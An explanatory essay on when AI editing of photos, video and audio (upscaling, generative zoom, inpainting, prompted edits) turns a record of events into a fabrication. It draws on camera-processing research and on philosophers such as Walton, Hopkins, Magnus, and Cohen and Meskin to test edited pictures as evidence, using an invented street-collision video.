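# When AI editing turns a record of events into a fabrication

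## What a camera records and what an AI edit changes

Photographs, videos and sound recordings serve as evidence in courts, newsrooms and insurance offices because the events they record helped produce them. Artificial intelligence (AI) software, much of it preinstalled on phones, can now sharpen these recordings, fill in missing parts, remove things, or redraw them from a typed instruction. Some uses are clearly harmless and others clearly produce fakes, but many fall in between. Philosophers of photography, lawmakers, forensic examiners and judges have applied different tests to these cases, and an edited picture can pass one and fail another.

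In an invented example, a resident at an upstairs window uses a phone to film the street for eleven seconds at dusk. A cyclist lies in the road, a hatchback pulls away, and a figure stands half behind a parked van. The hatchback's number plate is a grey smear with only a few pixels per character. The figure is blurred, and the van hides one arm. Investigators want to know which car it was and whether the figure had anything in either hand. Somebody runs the video through an AI tool, which produces a crisp plate, a recognisable face, and a second arm that ends in an empty hand.

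The unedited street video had some worth as evidence because light from the car and the person set the values in the file. A different license plate would have left a somewhat different blur. This is called counterfactual dependence, meaning that the picture would have been different if the scene had been different. A thermometer's reading depends on the temperature of the room in the same way, unlike the reading shown in a painting of a thermometer. The philosopher Kendall Walton based his claim that people literally see things through photographs on this dependence.

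A *record* is a photograph, video or sound recording that someone presents as showing what happened. A *fabrication* is something that someone presents as a record although a part that matters did not come from the event. The rival views make this definition exact in different ways, so they disagree about which AI edits turn a record into a fabrication.

The *evidential value* of a record is how far it should move a reasonable person's belief about a particular question, so the street video can be strong evidence about whether a car drove off but weak evidence about whose car it was. The usual measure is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if a stated rival claim is true. If a smudge like the one at the figure's visible hand would appear in 60 of 100 such videos when the person holds a bag, and in 20 of 100 when the hand is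 empty, the ratio is 3 in favour of the bag. A ratio of 1 gives no reason to change one's belief.

### From the street to the file

A phone does a great deal of computing to turn light into a photo before anyone edits it with an AI tool. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio et al., 2021) describes the steps.

A sensor is a grid of light detectors, roughly one to a pixel. To get colour, manufacturers cover the grid with a mosaic of tiny filters, most often half green, a quarter red and a quarter blue. A pixel under a red filter records only red, so software estimates its green and blue values from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing. To estimate the missing green, it averages nearby green readings, giving more weight to neighbours whose red resembles the pixel's own so that colour doesn't smear across an edge. Two of each pixel's three colour values are estimated this way,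 and Delbracio and colleagues joke in a footnote that two thirds of every picture is "made up". The estimated green still comes from green light measured a pixel away, so a greener car would have produced a greener result.

Before demosaicing, the phone's image processor also subtracts the small signal the sensor gives even in darkness, fills in values for dead detectors from their neighbours, and brightens the corners, where the lens delivers less light. Afterwards it estimates the colour of the lighting and divides it out, so that white paper under a yellow street lamp looks white. Lookup tables that specialists tune by eye then adjust the colours, and a maker may sell the same camera with more vivid colour settings in Asia and South America than in Europe and North America. A judgement from the photo that the hatchback was dark green therefore depends on the processor's estimate of the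 street lamp's colour and on the specialists' taste.

Tone mapping comes next and reduces the sensor's 1,024 to 16,384 brightness levels to the 256 to 1,024 of an ordinary file. Simple tone mapping applies one rising curve to the whole picture, so a brighter reading never ends up darker than a dimmer one. Local tone mapping treats each neighbourhood separately and can reverse that order. Noise reduction replaces each pixel with a weighted average of others, ŷ = Σ wᵢyᵢ, in which the weights wᵢ add up to one and pixels that look alike count for more. Unsharp masking, the classic sharpening method, subtracts a blurred copy of the picture from the original to isolate the fine detail, then adds a fraction of that detail back. Finally, the phone compresses the result, which discards some detail. Video compression also builds most frames partly out of blocks from neighbouring frames.

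Some of these steps, which a chip called the image signal processor (ISP) carries out, do more damage than others. In the test pipeline of *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026), someone who knows the settings can undo the tone and colour steps. Demosaicing and noise reduction cause most of the distortion in that pipeline, and compression adds some more.

A phone photograph doesn't always come from a single exposure either. Many phones take a burst of frames, line them up and merge them to reduce noise. Averaging divides the noise by the square root of the number of frames, so four frames of a still scene have half the noise of one. Some features merge frames for other reasons. According to Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10*, the phone's Auto Best Take searches up to 150 frames of a group photo for one in which everybody looks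 right, and blends several if it finds none. Each face in the blend looked that way at some point, but the group as a whole never did at any one moment.

An ordinary photo file straight from a phone consists largely of computed pixels. The phone computes them from readings of the scene, using fairly general rules. Recent phones also use generative AI, which can invent detail. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026) shows a licence plate that a camera's lens could not resolve and that AI zoom redrew. The R became an A, the M became an N, and the 8 looks like a B. In other examples, AI zoom changed a person's gaze and the shape of their mouth and teeth, and AI brightening of a dark picture left a QR code that no longer scans. Masud and colleagues judge that most invented detail is harmless, such as a crisper edge or a bit of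 texture. Invention becomes more likely as the zoom factor rises.

Examiners and courts care about the *original file*, the recording as the device first saved it, but that file can now contain letters that were never on the plate. Masud and colleagues propose that the phone save about 180 kilobytes of extra data with each picture, so that a viewer could rebuild the picture as it was just before the generative step. Lynch and Hanna (2025), writing for Google in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, argue against sorting pictures into "AI" and "not AI", partly because people then assume that every unlabelled picture is free of AI.

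### Edits, in order of what the model supplies

Kinds of edit differ greatly in how much they draw on what researchers call a *learned prior*, which is what an AI model expects pictures or sounds to be like based on its training data, not the scene at hand. A model trained on many number plates will draw clean characters over a grey smear, whether or not the smear has enough detail to identify them. In a *generative edit*, a model adds new content from its learned prior. *Enhancement* is processing meant to make a recording easier to see or hear, and many tools sold as enhancers make generative edits. The order below is rough, since heavy noise removal on a nearly black frame can draw more on the prior than mild enlargement does.

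Changing a photo's brightness or contrast remaps its pixel values, so the same pattern comes out lighter or darker. The edit loses information only where it pushes values off the end of the scale. For example, 250 and 255 may both become 255, and nobody can separate them again.

Simple resizing doesn't use a learned prior either. The common method, bilinear interpolation, sets each new pixel to a weighted average of the four nearest old ones, so it puts 120 halfway between a pixel of 100 and a pixel of 140. Enlarging the plate in the street video this way leaves it blurred.

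With learned noise reduction a model comes in. Engineers train a network on pairs of noisy and clean pictures until it turns the noisy one into something close to the clean one. A noisy frame goes in, the network supplies a general idea of what clean surfaces look like, and a smooth frame comes out. How much of that frame comes from the scene depends on how good the readings were. The standard formula for this kind of reconstruction, which appears in *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026), picks the picture x that minimises

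‖A(x) − y‖² / 2σ² + g(x)

Here y is the recorded data, A is whatever the camera did to the scene (blurring, shrinking), σ is the strength of the noise, and g is a penalty for looking unlike the pictures the model knows. As σ grows, the first term shrinks and the prior, expressed by g, has more influence. Suppose a pixel reads 80 while the prior favours 120, with bell-shaped uncertainty around both numbers. If the reading is nine times as precise as the prior, the answer is 84. If the prior is nine times as precise, the answer is 116, and the measurement has little effect. A network trained only on pairs of noisy and clean images never computes this sum explicitly, but it has to strike a similar balance.

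Training also affects what a network does where the image data are insufficient. A network trained only to minimise error tends to blur doubtful areas, because averaging the possibilities keeps the error low. To get more attractive pictures, engineers add training signals that reward realism, and Masud and colleagues trace most invented content to those signals. A neural network in the camera therefore does not necessarily invent content. In *The Need for Neural ISP in the Small-Pixel Era* (2026), a single network trained for one sensor and lens handled demosaicing, noise reduction and lens correction together and recovered detail that traditional processing missed.

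AI upscaling, which researchers call super-resolution, enlarges a small picture and adds new detail. Enlarging a picture from 128 × 128 pixels to 512 × 512 means producing sixteen pixels for every original one. *Hallucination Score* (Ren et al., 2025) explains that many sharp pictures would shrink to the same small one, and that older methods average over them, which gives blur, while generative methods pick one. The chosen picture can be sharp, detailed and wrong, and researchers call the wrong parts hallucinations. The technology site Android Authority showed eight versions of one person from a single upscaling algorithm, with small differences in the eyes, eyebrows and hairline. All eight had the same input, so the differences between them don't come from the person.

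One way to check an upscaled plate is to shrink it again and compare it with the recorded blur. A mismatch would count against the upscaled version, but a match proves little, because different images can shrink to the same one. Four pixels of 100 each average to 100, and so do two of 0 and two of 200. *HalluGen* (2025) calls this kind of invention, which is consistent with everything the instrument measured, an "extrinsic" hallucination.

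Upscaling can still recover real detail. Google's earlier long-range zoom, according to Android Authority, drew it from tiny shifts between successive frames, which hand-held phone video also has. Generative zoom can also do well when the lens has delivered enough detail. Boone and Rathi (2026), in *The Pixel 11 series*, announced a 120-fold zoom for Google's latest phones. Bhutani (2026), in *The Pixel 11 Pro's 120x zoom is ridiculous*, tried it in good light on a sign across a large park and could read the lettering. But the zoom also added a faint pattern to the building's window panes that closer inspection showed was not there, and it turned small print on a can in a dim room into gibberish. Gibberish is easy to spot, but an error is harder to notice when the letters are well formed, as they are on the plate that Masud and colleagues show.

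In frame interpolation, a model generates one or more new frames between two neighbouring recorded frames, usually for smooth slow motion. At 30 frames a second, a car travelling at 15 metres a second moves half a metre between frames, and placing it midway is probably accurate. If a hand opens and closes within that thirtieth of a second, neither recorded frame shows it, and the new frames will show the hand moving smoothly from one recorded position to the other.

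Filling a masked area (inpainting) relies more heavily on the prior. The user marks a region, often types what should go there, and the model generates content to fit the surroundings. The figure in the street video could have gained its second arm this way. The van blocked all light from that arm, so apart from a stray shadow or reflection, the original file would have been the same if the hand had held a bottle. The surroundings limit where the arm could plausibly extend from the shoulder, and the prior supplies the rest, including the empty hand.

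Removing an object works the same way, except that the software fills the gap with background. If someone removes the van, whatever appears in its place is invented. Removing the figure deletes pixels that recorded the scene and replaces them with likely pavement, so the edit destroys part of the record as well as adding something false. Phone software presents such removals as routine. Google suggests asking its photo app to "remove the reflections on the window", but in a photo of a street at dusk, a reflection might be the only view of the driver.

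Prompted editing of the whole picture is at the far end. The user gives the model a picture and an instruction, such as "make it brighter", and the model generates a complete new picture that follows the instruction and otherwise resembles the old one. Everything the viewer sees of the scene has passed through the model's internal summary of the photograph. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows an editor that carried out its instructions plausibly but also, without being asked, beautified a person in one picture and moved an elephant in another.

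Nearly all of these edits have counterparts in audio. Turning up the volume or filtering out a steady hum corresponds to adjusting brightness. Learned speech cleaners use patterns of what speech usually sounds like to help separate a voice from noise. Bandwidth extension is the audio version of upscaling. An old-style telephone line cuts off the high frequencies that do most to distinguish an "s" from an "f", so a model that restores them may be choosing the consonant. Other tools fill dropouts, remove a speaker, or regenerate a sentence in a cloned voice with one word changed. If someone shouts in the street video, AI edits can change the words just as they can change the plate.

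### Why the look of an edit is a poor guide

A prompted edit can replace every pixel in a photograph while a viewer notices only the requested change. In most current editors, an encoder first compresses the picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, called a latent. A generator then produces a new latent, guided by the old one and the instruction, and a decoder turns the new latent into a complete picture, regenerating even the parts nobody asked to change. In *TGIF2*, Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with a masked edit that adds skis to a photograph. Software can paste only the masked region back into the original, which leaves all other pixels unchanged, or it can keep the fully regenerated picture. In the regenerated version, close inspection shows slight differences in the person's teeth, sunglasses and beard, although the face is well outside the mask. As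 Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos (2026) point out in *DiffusionPrint*, regeneration also removes the camera sensor's noise, which many forensic tools use to find tampering.

The repainting shifts a picture in a consistent direction. *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested four editors on 120 images by instructing them ten times in a row to change nothing. A perfect editor would score 1 on the structural similarity scale, meaning the images are identical. The photographs ended between 0.81 for the best editor's best category and 0.01 for the worst. When the parts of two models were run separately, the generator accounted for most of the drift in broad features such as colour and tone, while encoding and decoding added a steadier error. Ten rounds is a harsh test, and a single pass changes much less. But people do edit in several rounds, and *Agent Banana* (2026)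 describes sequences in which every step looked realistic while supposedly untouched regions drifted towards the textures the generator tends to produce. Training can reduce the effect. In *ACEdit* (2026), a retrained editor kept a scene much more stable than the original model, which lost detail and shifted colour over twenty steps, most of them instructions to leave the image unchanged.

An edit can falsify a frame by changing very few pixels. A frame of high-definition video has about two million. If one character on the hatchback's plate covers six pixels by ten, redrawing it from an 8 to a B changes at most 60 pixels, about 0.003 per cent of the frame, and points the police to a different car. Brightening the frame alters nearly every pixel without making the plate any more or less legible.

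Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *VHA*, offer evidence that the mismatch is general. They had 200 people rate how badly 540 outputs from six generative upscalers had altered the content of the true picture. PSNR, a standard score of pixel-by-pixel similarity, correlated with those ratings at only 0.16, and the structural similarity score at 0.01. In one example, an output that had turned a building into a rock formation got the better PSNR score. The researchers told raters to ignore differences in sharpness and noise, which lowers these correlations by design, though probably not all the way to zero. A measure that Ryou and colleagues built correlated with the ratings at 0.62. It generates questions about what each picture contains, down to the wording of a sign, and checks whether the answers are the same for the output and the true picture.

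## The view that a record must depend on the scene itself

Ryou and colleagues could compare each upscaled picture with the true one. Investigators with the street video have only the blurred footage, so they need a way to judge an edit without knowing the right answer. One way is to look at how the picture was made and ask whether each thing it shows came from the scene. Philosophers developed this idea for film photographs, and Kendall Walton's version has provoked far more discussion than any other.

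### Walton's argument

In *Transparent Pictures*, Walton (1984) asks why photographs seem so realistic when photographers have so much control over them and so many chances to falsify. He answers that photographs are *transparent*, meaning that people literally see things through them. On this view, someone who looks at an old photograph of their great-grandfather sees him, much as people see distant things through telescopes and things around corners in mirrors. Cohen and Meskin reject this conclusion in *Photographs Are Not Transparent*, but they clearly describe the three similarities between photographs and ordinary sight on which it rests.

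Walton starts from counterfactual dependence. If the great-grandfather had smiled instead of frowning, the photograph would have looked different, just as he would have looked different to somebody in the room.

A careful drawing can depend on its subject too. Suppose the resident at the upstairs window had drawn the street instead of filming it. If a lorry had pulled away rather than a hatchback, the drawing would presumably have shown a lorry, but only because the resident noticed one. Walton therefore adds that the dependence must not work by way of anyone's beliefs. He first expressed this by calling photographs "mechanical", a word he later found unclear. In his later wording, which Magnus (2023) quotes in *Generative AI and photographic transparency*, photographs depend on their objects even when the beliefs and other mental states of the photographer and everyone else are held fixed.

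This condition matters a good deal for evidence because a picture made from a belief can't be used to check that belief. *Arrangement and Timing* (Cavedon-Taylor, 2021) gives the example of Leland Stanford, who wanted to know whether a galloping horse ever has all its hooves off the ground. Stanford went to the photographer Eadweard Muybridge rather than a painter, because painters could only have painted what they already believed about horses. Similarly, the resident's drawing would add little to the resident's account of the evening. The video can contradict that account, or show a figure behind the van whom the resident never noticed.

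The remaining similarity between looking at a photograph and looking at the scene itself is the kind of mistake people make. Walton imagined a machine that detects light and prints a description of the scene in words. The description doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, and a different scene would produce a different text, yet reading the printout is plainly not seeing the scene. Walton's explanation is that text causes different mistakes. A reader may mistake "house" for "horse", whereas someone looking at a house, or at a photograph of one, is more likely to mistake it for a barn. Photographs, in his terms, preserve real similarity relations, meaning that things that are hard to tell apart in the picture really do look alike. An 8 on a blurred number plate can be mistaken for a B because they look alike, whereas a B heard over a bad telephone line can be mistaken for a D because they sound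 alike.

Walton never thought that mechanical causation was enough for seeing. In *Looking Again through Photographs*, a reply to his critic Edwin Martin, Walton (1986) accepted that further restrictions are necessary. Martin's counterexamples included footprints, seismographs and photographs too badly exposed to show anything, all of which the world causes just as mechanically as it causes a good photograph. Nobody sees a foot through a footprint, but a footprint can be excellent evidence of who crossed a flower bed, so settling the dispute about literal seeing would not settle how good a picture is as evidence. The parts of Walton's argument that bear on editing are the dependence on the scene and the condition about beliefs, a combination that Gregory Currie, another philosopher of photography, calls "natural dependence". In *Photography, aesthetics of*, Currie (2011) warns that his arguments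 apply most straightforwardly to unmanipulated pictures, since digital changes blur the line between photographs and handmade images.

### Hopkins on a system that works properly

Robert Hopkins makes a stronger claim in *Factive Pictorial Experience*. He argues that when every part of the photographic system works as it should, the experience of looking at a traditional film photograph is factive, which means that nobody can have it unless things are as it represents them. Seeing that a bus is full is factive in this sense, because if the bus is half empty, the person only seems to see that it is full. Likewise, if a viewer sees in such a photograph that a river was frozen, then it was frozen.

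Film photographs do mislead people. Some are blurred or show two scenes on one frame, some show a lookalike of a royal, and some have had a disgraced official airbrushed out. Hopkins answers that in every such case something broke a rule for how photography should work, and that these rules can be stated without mentioning accuracy. For instance, a shutter should let in enough light to leave a varied pattern on the film, but not so much that the pattern washes out. Without independent rules, his claim would amount to saying that accurate photographs are accurate. He thinks handmade pictures have no such rules. A court artist may be colour-blind or mistake a woman for a man, and the only rule that would guarantee an accurate sketch is that the artist must get the facts right.

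The two accounts differ over small faults. If snow comes out greenish in a photograph, Walton can say that the viewer sees the snow but misperceives its colour, while Hopkins has to attribute the picture to a malfunction. But Hopkins can explain why a photograph gives knowledge and not just a lucky true belief. The belief is true because the system that produced the picture guarantees it. In practice, viewers usually can't confirm that everything worked, so they take the risk of assuming it did.

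Hopkins considers several ways in which digital photography might upset this. He argues that easy editing doesn't affect pictures that nobody has edited, although people may stop trusting those too if they can't tell which is which. The problem is more serious if designers built the system partly so that users could change what it shows, because then the system can work properly and still show something false. His other worry is interpolation, the kind of estimate that phones make in demosaicing. The same neighbouring readings could occur with a different colour, so even a perfect camera can get the colour wrong. The picture is then no longer factive for the features that software estimates, but it remains factive for the others. Hopkins expected interpolation to increase, since digital processing is always under pressure "to capture more by recording less".

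AI zoom supports this. When the phone in Masud and colleagues' example turned an R on a licence plate into an A, the software was working as designed. By Hopkins's reasoning, pictures from that zoom can't be factive about small lettering, though they may be factive about the presence of a car. But factivity is too strict a standard for evidence. It puts an invented letter in the same class as a green value taken from a neighbouring pixel, and almost no digital colour photograph would meet it for colour. It is still worth asking whether a picture is factive about each feature separately.

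A second paper by Hopkins, *The Real Challenge to Photography (as Communicative Representational Art)*, drops the requirement of accuracy but keeps the one about mental states. Hopkins calls a picture an *imprint* when the scene fixes what it shows through a chain of causes, each sufficient for the next, that includes nobody's actions or mental states. A police officer who takes a fingerprint may supply the paper and tell the suspect how hard to press, and the result is still an imprint. If the officer then retouches the print with a pen, it is no longer an imprint, even if the added lines match the finger exactly, because those lines depend on what the officer saw and wanted. Hopkins allows digital changes that only select from the content, such as an automatic filter that turns a colour picture black and white, but excludes those that add or change content. An imprint may also distort the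 scene. A lens that stretches every face at the edge of the frame still produces imprints, and somebody who knows the lens can correct for it.

### Testing one feature at a time

These ideas yield a test for edited pictures. If somebody wants to rely on a feature of the picture, such as the empty hand, the test is whether the picture would have shown a definite alternative, such as a hand holding a bottle, if that had been in the scene instead. Everything else about the edit must stay the same, including the software, its settings, the instruction, any random numbers the software uses and the beliefs of the people involved.

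The last few words matter because a prompted editor regenerates the whole frame. A different number plate might slightly change the tint of the sky, which isn't the kind of dependence a record needs. The random numbers matter too, because a generator that draws a new face on each run produces differences unrelated to who was in the street. On this view, an edited picture presented as a record is a fabrication if it fails the test on a feature that matters to the question at hand.

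Brightening the street video preserves nearly everything it recorded. If the figure had raised an arm, the brighter frame would show a raised arm. The edit loses only the details in highlights that it pushes to pure white. But one feature of the video can stop depending on the scene without anyone noticing. If the software brightens every frame to the same average level, a street at dusk will look about as bright as the same street at noon, so the edited frame is no use for deciding whether the driver could have seen the cyclist.

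With the parked van removed, the image fails this test in two places. The pavement the software filled in where the van stood would look much the same whatever had been lying there, and the frame would show no van whether or not one had been parked in the street. The missing van could matter a lot if the dispute is about whether the figure was hiding. The cyclist and the hatchback still pass, provided the software pasted the new patch into the original frame and left the rest alone.

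Suppose next that the figure is wearing a surgical mask and someone uses a tool to remove it. The eyes and hairline are as reliable as they were in the recording, but the tool has invented the mouth and chin. It would have drawn the same face whether or not there was a moustache under the mask, although a large beard might have pushed the cloth out and left a hint. People recognise faces as a whole, so a neighbour who says "that's him" may be relying partly on the recorded eyes and partly on the invented mouth, and nothing in the picture shows which parts were invented.

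If a tool keeps the figure's original pixels and regenerates the background, the figure's coat and posture still depend on the scene. The place does not, and neither does any relation between the figure and its surroundings, such as how far the figure stood from the cyclist. A relation can fail to depend on the scene even when both of the things it relates do. Magnus imagines cutting a funny hat out of one photograph and pasting it onto another of Abraham Lincoln, and notes that on Walton's view a viewer would see Lincoln and see a hat, but would not see Lincoln wearing it. Similarly, when a phone blends a group photo from several frames, each face depends on the scene but the shared moment does not.

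The processed video from the upstairs window, with its crisp plate and second arm, shows that the results for a single recording can be mixed.

| What the edited video shows | What might have happened instead | Would the edited video have shown that? |
|---|---|---|
| A car pulls away | The car stays where it is | Yes |
| The car is a hatchback | It is a lorry | Yes |
| One character on the plate is an 8 | It is a 1 | Probably, since a 1 leaves a paler smear |
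| The same character is an 8 | It is a B | Hardly, since the smears are nearly alike |
| The hidden hand is empty | It holds a bottle | No |

A feature that fails the test may still be true. The hidden hand may really have been empty, just as a stuck thermometer is right when the room happens to be at the temperature where it stuck. But the edited video would have shown an empty hand in any case, so its likelihood ratio on that question is 1, and it is no evidence either way. Viewers can also be misled by a feature that passes. Footage of a staged accident or a lookalike passes completely, because the picture depends on the people who were in front of the camera.

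The test also applies to sound, which Hopkins mentions as a possible parallel to photographs. If a model has restored the high frequencies of a telephone call, one can ask whether the restored word would still have been "fine" if the speaker had said "sign".

### Magnus's puzzle

Walton's condition about beliefs excludes drawings and admits photographs, but Magnus noticed that it seems to admit AI-generated images too. He typed "Abraham Lincoln in a funny hat; portrait; historically accurate" into a version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and got a recognisable Lincoln with something like a pom-pom on the back of his head. The algorithm produced the features of the face from the prompt, whereas in a drawing they would have come from Magnus's beliefs about Lincoln's face. By Walton's condition, seeing Lincoln in this image seems to be the same sort of thing as seeing him in a photograph.

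Magnus thinks that this conclusion is wrong but harder to refute than one might expect. It isn't enough to object that the image merely depicts Lincoln, as the head on a penny does, because many photographs also depict things and are still mechanical. Users of such programs often bring in their beliefs by picking a favourite from several images and feeding it back in with a revised prompt, but Magnus used the first result he got. The engineers who built the generator had beliefs about algorithms and data sets that affected the picture, but their beliefs about Lincoln played no more part in it than his own.

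Magnus finds it implausible that the image doesn't depend on Lincoln. If Lincoln had lost his nose as a boy, the photographs of him in the training data would have shown it, and the generated nose would probably have looked different. An image can also depend on its subject through a series of copies. One portrait of the young Lincoln appeared in an 1890s magazine as a printed reproduction of a photograph of a daguerreotype (an early photograph on a metal plate), and readers who could see Lincoln in the daguerreotype could see him in the magazine. The training data probably include some paintings too, but the puzzle would remain for a generator trained only on photographs.

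In his blog post *AI can't let me see Karl Marx*, Magnus finds a better answer in Walton's passage about the machine that prints descriptions. An image generator is roughly that machine in reverse. It turns text into pictures, so it makes verbal mistakes. A request for an orange colour scheme may produce pictures of fruit. When Magnus asked for "Ehbruham Lynkon" in a funny hat, the man in the picture no longer looked much like Lincoln. The generator Midjourney reliably drew Karl Marx when asked for him by name, but the prompt "karl marks" produced a street scene, a jar of ointment, a bird on a door knob and a scruffy man in glasses. Photographs lead only to visual confusions. Because generated images are also open to verbal ones, Magnus concludes that they are less transparent than photographs.

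This argument is persuasive about images generated from a name, but it depends on where the text enters the process. Typing a misspelt name into a photo archive can also bring up the wrong man, and nobody thinks less of the photograph for that. Magnus could answer that the words typed into an archive only select a finished picture, whereas those typed into a generator help determine what the picture shows.

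His answer helps much less with edits to real photographs, where the input is a picture and the mistakes are visual. The R that became an A on the plate from Masud and colleagues is the kind of confusion that Walton expects from photographs and from eyes. An AI upscaler with no text input could satisfy the similarity condition and still produce the wrong registration.

Dependence does better here, as long as we specify what depends on what. The generated picture of Lincoln depends on how he generally looked, as many photographs recorded it. It might show roughly what he looked like, but it can't be a record of an event because it doesn't depend on anything he did on a particular day. Similarly, a generated arm depends on thousands of real arms in the training data, but not on the arm behind the van. The difference could be hard to spot with a famous face. If a model has learned a celebrity's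 features from the internet, it may turn a blurred face into an excellent likeness, with every mole correct. But the model might have drawn the celebrity even if the person in the street had been a lookalike, so nothing in the picture shows that the celebrity was there.

### Whether beliefs come in through the prompt or the model

Magnus's single prompt contained almost nothing about Lincoln's face, but editing instructions can contain much more. "Make it brighter" includes no claim about the street, while "Sharpen the plate, the last character is an 8" does. The crisp 8 that results depends on the typist's opinion, just as a drawing depends on its maker's. Reversing the test, by keeping the scene fixed and changing the belief, identifies such cases. If a detective who suspected a different car would have got a different plate, the picture reflects the detective's suspicion and can't confirm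 it.

People's beliefs can also get into an image without anyone typing them. If an investigator with a suspect in mind picks the closest likeness from a set like Android Authority's eight upscaled versions of one person, that choice puts the suspicion into the picture. Photographers also choose among shots, but the scene shaped every shot, whereas the eight versions differ only in what the software made up.

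The learned prior is a less clear case. It works rather like an artist's expectations, in that a sketch artist who couldn't see the hidden arm would also draw a likely one. But Walton's condition concerns people's mental states, and nobody involved need have any belief about this arm. Hopkins makes a similar point about colour interpolation, where the camera relies on what is statistically likely and no person does the guessing.

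The answer makes no difference for the hidden arm, which fails anyway because the scene didn't determine what the model drew. It matters when the model's output depends partly on the recording. Suppose an upscaler draws a B because the smear resembles the smears that Bs left in its training data. The result depends on the scene, and no person's belief comes between them. Yet the upscaler can make the same kind of error as a court artist, mistaking one thing for another and then drawing it cleanly. Walton's condition kept such errors out of photographs as long as only people could make them. Neural networks can make them too, so an image can now satisfy the condition without the protection that made the condition valuable.

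One could respond by counting a learned prior as a belief. That would disqualify every phone whose noise reduction uses a trained network, including those whose networks recover real detail that older processing missed. It seems better to reserve the word "belief" for people and check whether the particular feature in dispute depends on the scene. This means accepting that "no human touched it" is no longer a good reason to trust a picture.

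### Where things are, and how much they depend

Currie and Noël Carroll object to Walton's claim that we see objects through photographs. A person who sees a coffee cup sees where it is in relation to them, but a photograph of Lincoln doesn't show viewers where Lincoln is in relation to them. Cohen and Meskin describe Walton's reply, in which someone sees a carnation by way of many mirrors at unknown angles. Walton holds that the viewer sees the flower despite having no idea in which direction it lies. Currie is willing to deny that this is seeing. Cohen and Meskin think Walton's examples leave room for a better version of the objection, based on whether a process reliably supplies information about an object's location, and they conclude that photographs are not transparent.

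Even if they're right, the street video's value as evidence hardly changes, because jurors need to know where the hatchback was in relation to the cyclist, not where it is in relation to the jury box. The objection does point to a gap in the dependence test, though. If someone films a real collision in one town and posts it as a collision in another, the recording still passes on every feature. Viewers have to learn the time and place from something else, such as the resident's word or a shop sign in the frame, and regenerating the background would destroy the sign.

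Another objection is that dependence comes in degrees, even in unedited pictures. *The New Theory of Photography* (Abell, Atencia-Linares and colleagues, 2018) discusses Lee Friedlander's *Stems*, a series of photographs of flower stems in vases. The photographs have so little depth of field that an extra stem at the back of a vase would not have changed the picture. The paper also reports Dominic Lopes's point that people can draw something by following how it looks, without a concept of what it is, so some drawings satisfy Walton's condition about beliefs. Photographs and drawings do differ, but a single picture can be like a photograph in some features and like a drawing in others.

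These examples don't refute the test. It already applies to one feature at a time, and an ordinary photograph can fail it on the extra stem without harm if nobody presents the photograph as showing how many stems there were. But the examples do show that a yes-or-no answer is often too crude. Take the pixel from the noise reduction example, where the camera reads 80 and the model's prior favours 120. If the reading is nine times as precise as the prior, the result is 84, and a lighter scene that made the camera read 90 would raise it to 93. If the prior is nine times as precise as the reading, the same change in the scene raises the result only from 116 to 117. Both versions strictly pass the test, but in the second the camera's reading has only a tenth of the weight, and no viewer would notice the change.

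The problem is worse for things that can't change by small steps, such as letters. Given blurred plates from this distance, an upscaler might draw an 8 for 60 of every 100 true 8s and for 55 of every 100 true Bs. Its output depends on the plate, but an 8 in that output is only about 1.1 times as probable if the character was an 8 as if it was a B, so it gives almost no reason to prefer one car over the other.

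## The view that what counts is how much information survives

An upscaler might draw an 8 on a license plate almost as often when the true character is a B as when it is an 8. It would pass the dependence test, but its output would hardly help anyone tell which of two cars was in the picture. It may be more useful to ask how much a viewer can learn about the scene from a picture, and how much of that remains after an edit.

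### What viewers learn and what they assume

Cohen and Meskin, in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, deny that people literally see through photographs, so they need another explanation of why a photograph counts as evidence when a painting of the same scene usually doesn't. They use a notion of information that the philosopher Fred Dretske took from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. A thermometer carries information about a room because a reading of 72°F makes it much more probable that the room is at 72°F, but it carries none about a second room that happens to be at the same temperature. The link between the reading and the room's temperature doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the thermometer.

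Photographs carry this sort of information about visible properties, such as the shape of a car or the colour of a coat, but not about where those things are in relation to the viewer. Cohen and Meskin call such a picture a "spatially agnostic informant". The street video is as informative in a courtroom across town as it was at the upstairs window. A mirror, by contrast, shows what something looks like only to a person standing in the right place.

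Some paintings and court sketches can do this too, so Cohen and Meskin also consider what viewers believe. People sort a picture into a type and judge it by what they believe about that type. They judge even an accurate portrait as a portrait, and everybody knows that portraits can be inaccurate, whereas people believe that photographs are generally informative. Birdwatchers probably extend similar trust to the illustrations they use to identify birds. Viewers rely on the type they think they are looking at, so somebody who mistakes a photograph for a painting gives it too little weight.

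The opposite mistake, trusting a picture that carries no information, matters more for AI edits. Cohen and Meskin point out in a footnote that an altered photograph may carry no information and still receive "an evidentiary status that it does not deserve". They thought trust in photographs had lasted because photographers mostly avoided manipulation, and they warned that cheap digital editing might erode that trust. Until that happens, an edit can remove information from a picture while viewers go on trusting it as a photograph.

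### Reliability and richness

Catharine Abell, in *The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, objects that this account leaves out how much information a picture carries and how easily people can get at it. A colour negative carries information about the colour of a coat, but a lawyer would show the jury the print, because jurors would have to work out the colour from the negative. Most people also believe court sketches generally carry information, but news programmes would show photographs instead if courts allowed it.

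Abell judges pictures on two separate scales, reliability and richness. Reliability is a property of the process that made the picture. Roughly, a process is more reliable the more things would have to differ from how they are for it to produce a wrong picture. Richness is the number of features of the scene that the picture carries information about and that viewers can see in it. In Abell's example, a portrait of a woman, the shape of a single hair counts toward richness if a different shape would have changed the portrait. If the portrait would have shown her hair differently only if she were bald, then only the fact that she has hair counts.

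By this definition, an upscaled face with separate eyelashes is no richer than the smear it came from if different eyelashes would have left the same smear. A picture's reliability and richness can also differ between types of feature. A black-and-white photograph may be reliable and rich about shapes but carry little information about colours. People also need different things from pictures. Abell's detective wants both reliability and richness from pictures of a crime scene, whereas a fashion stylist looking at the Paris catwalks for ideas cares more about richness.

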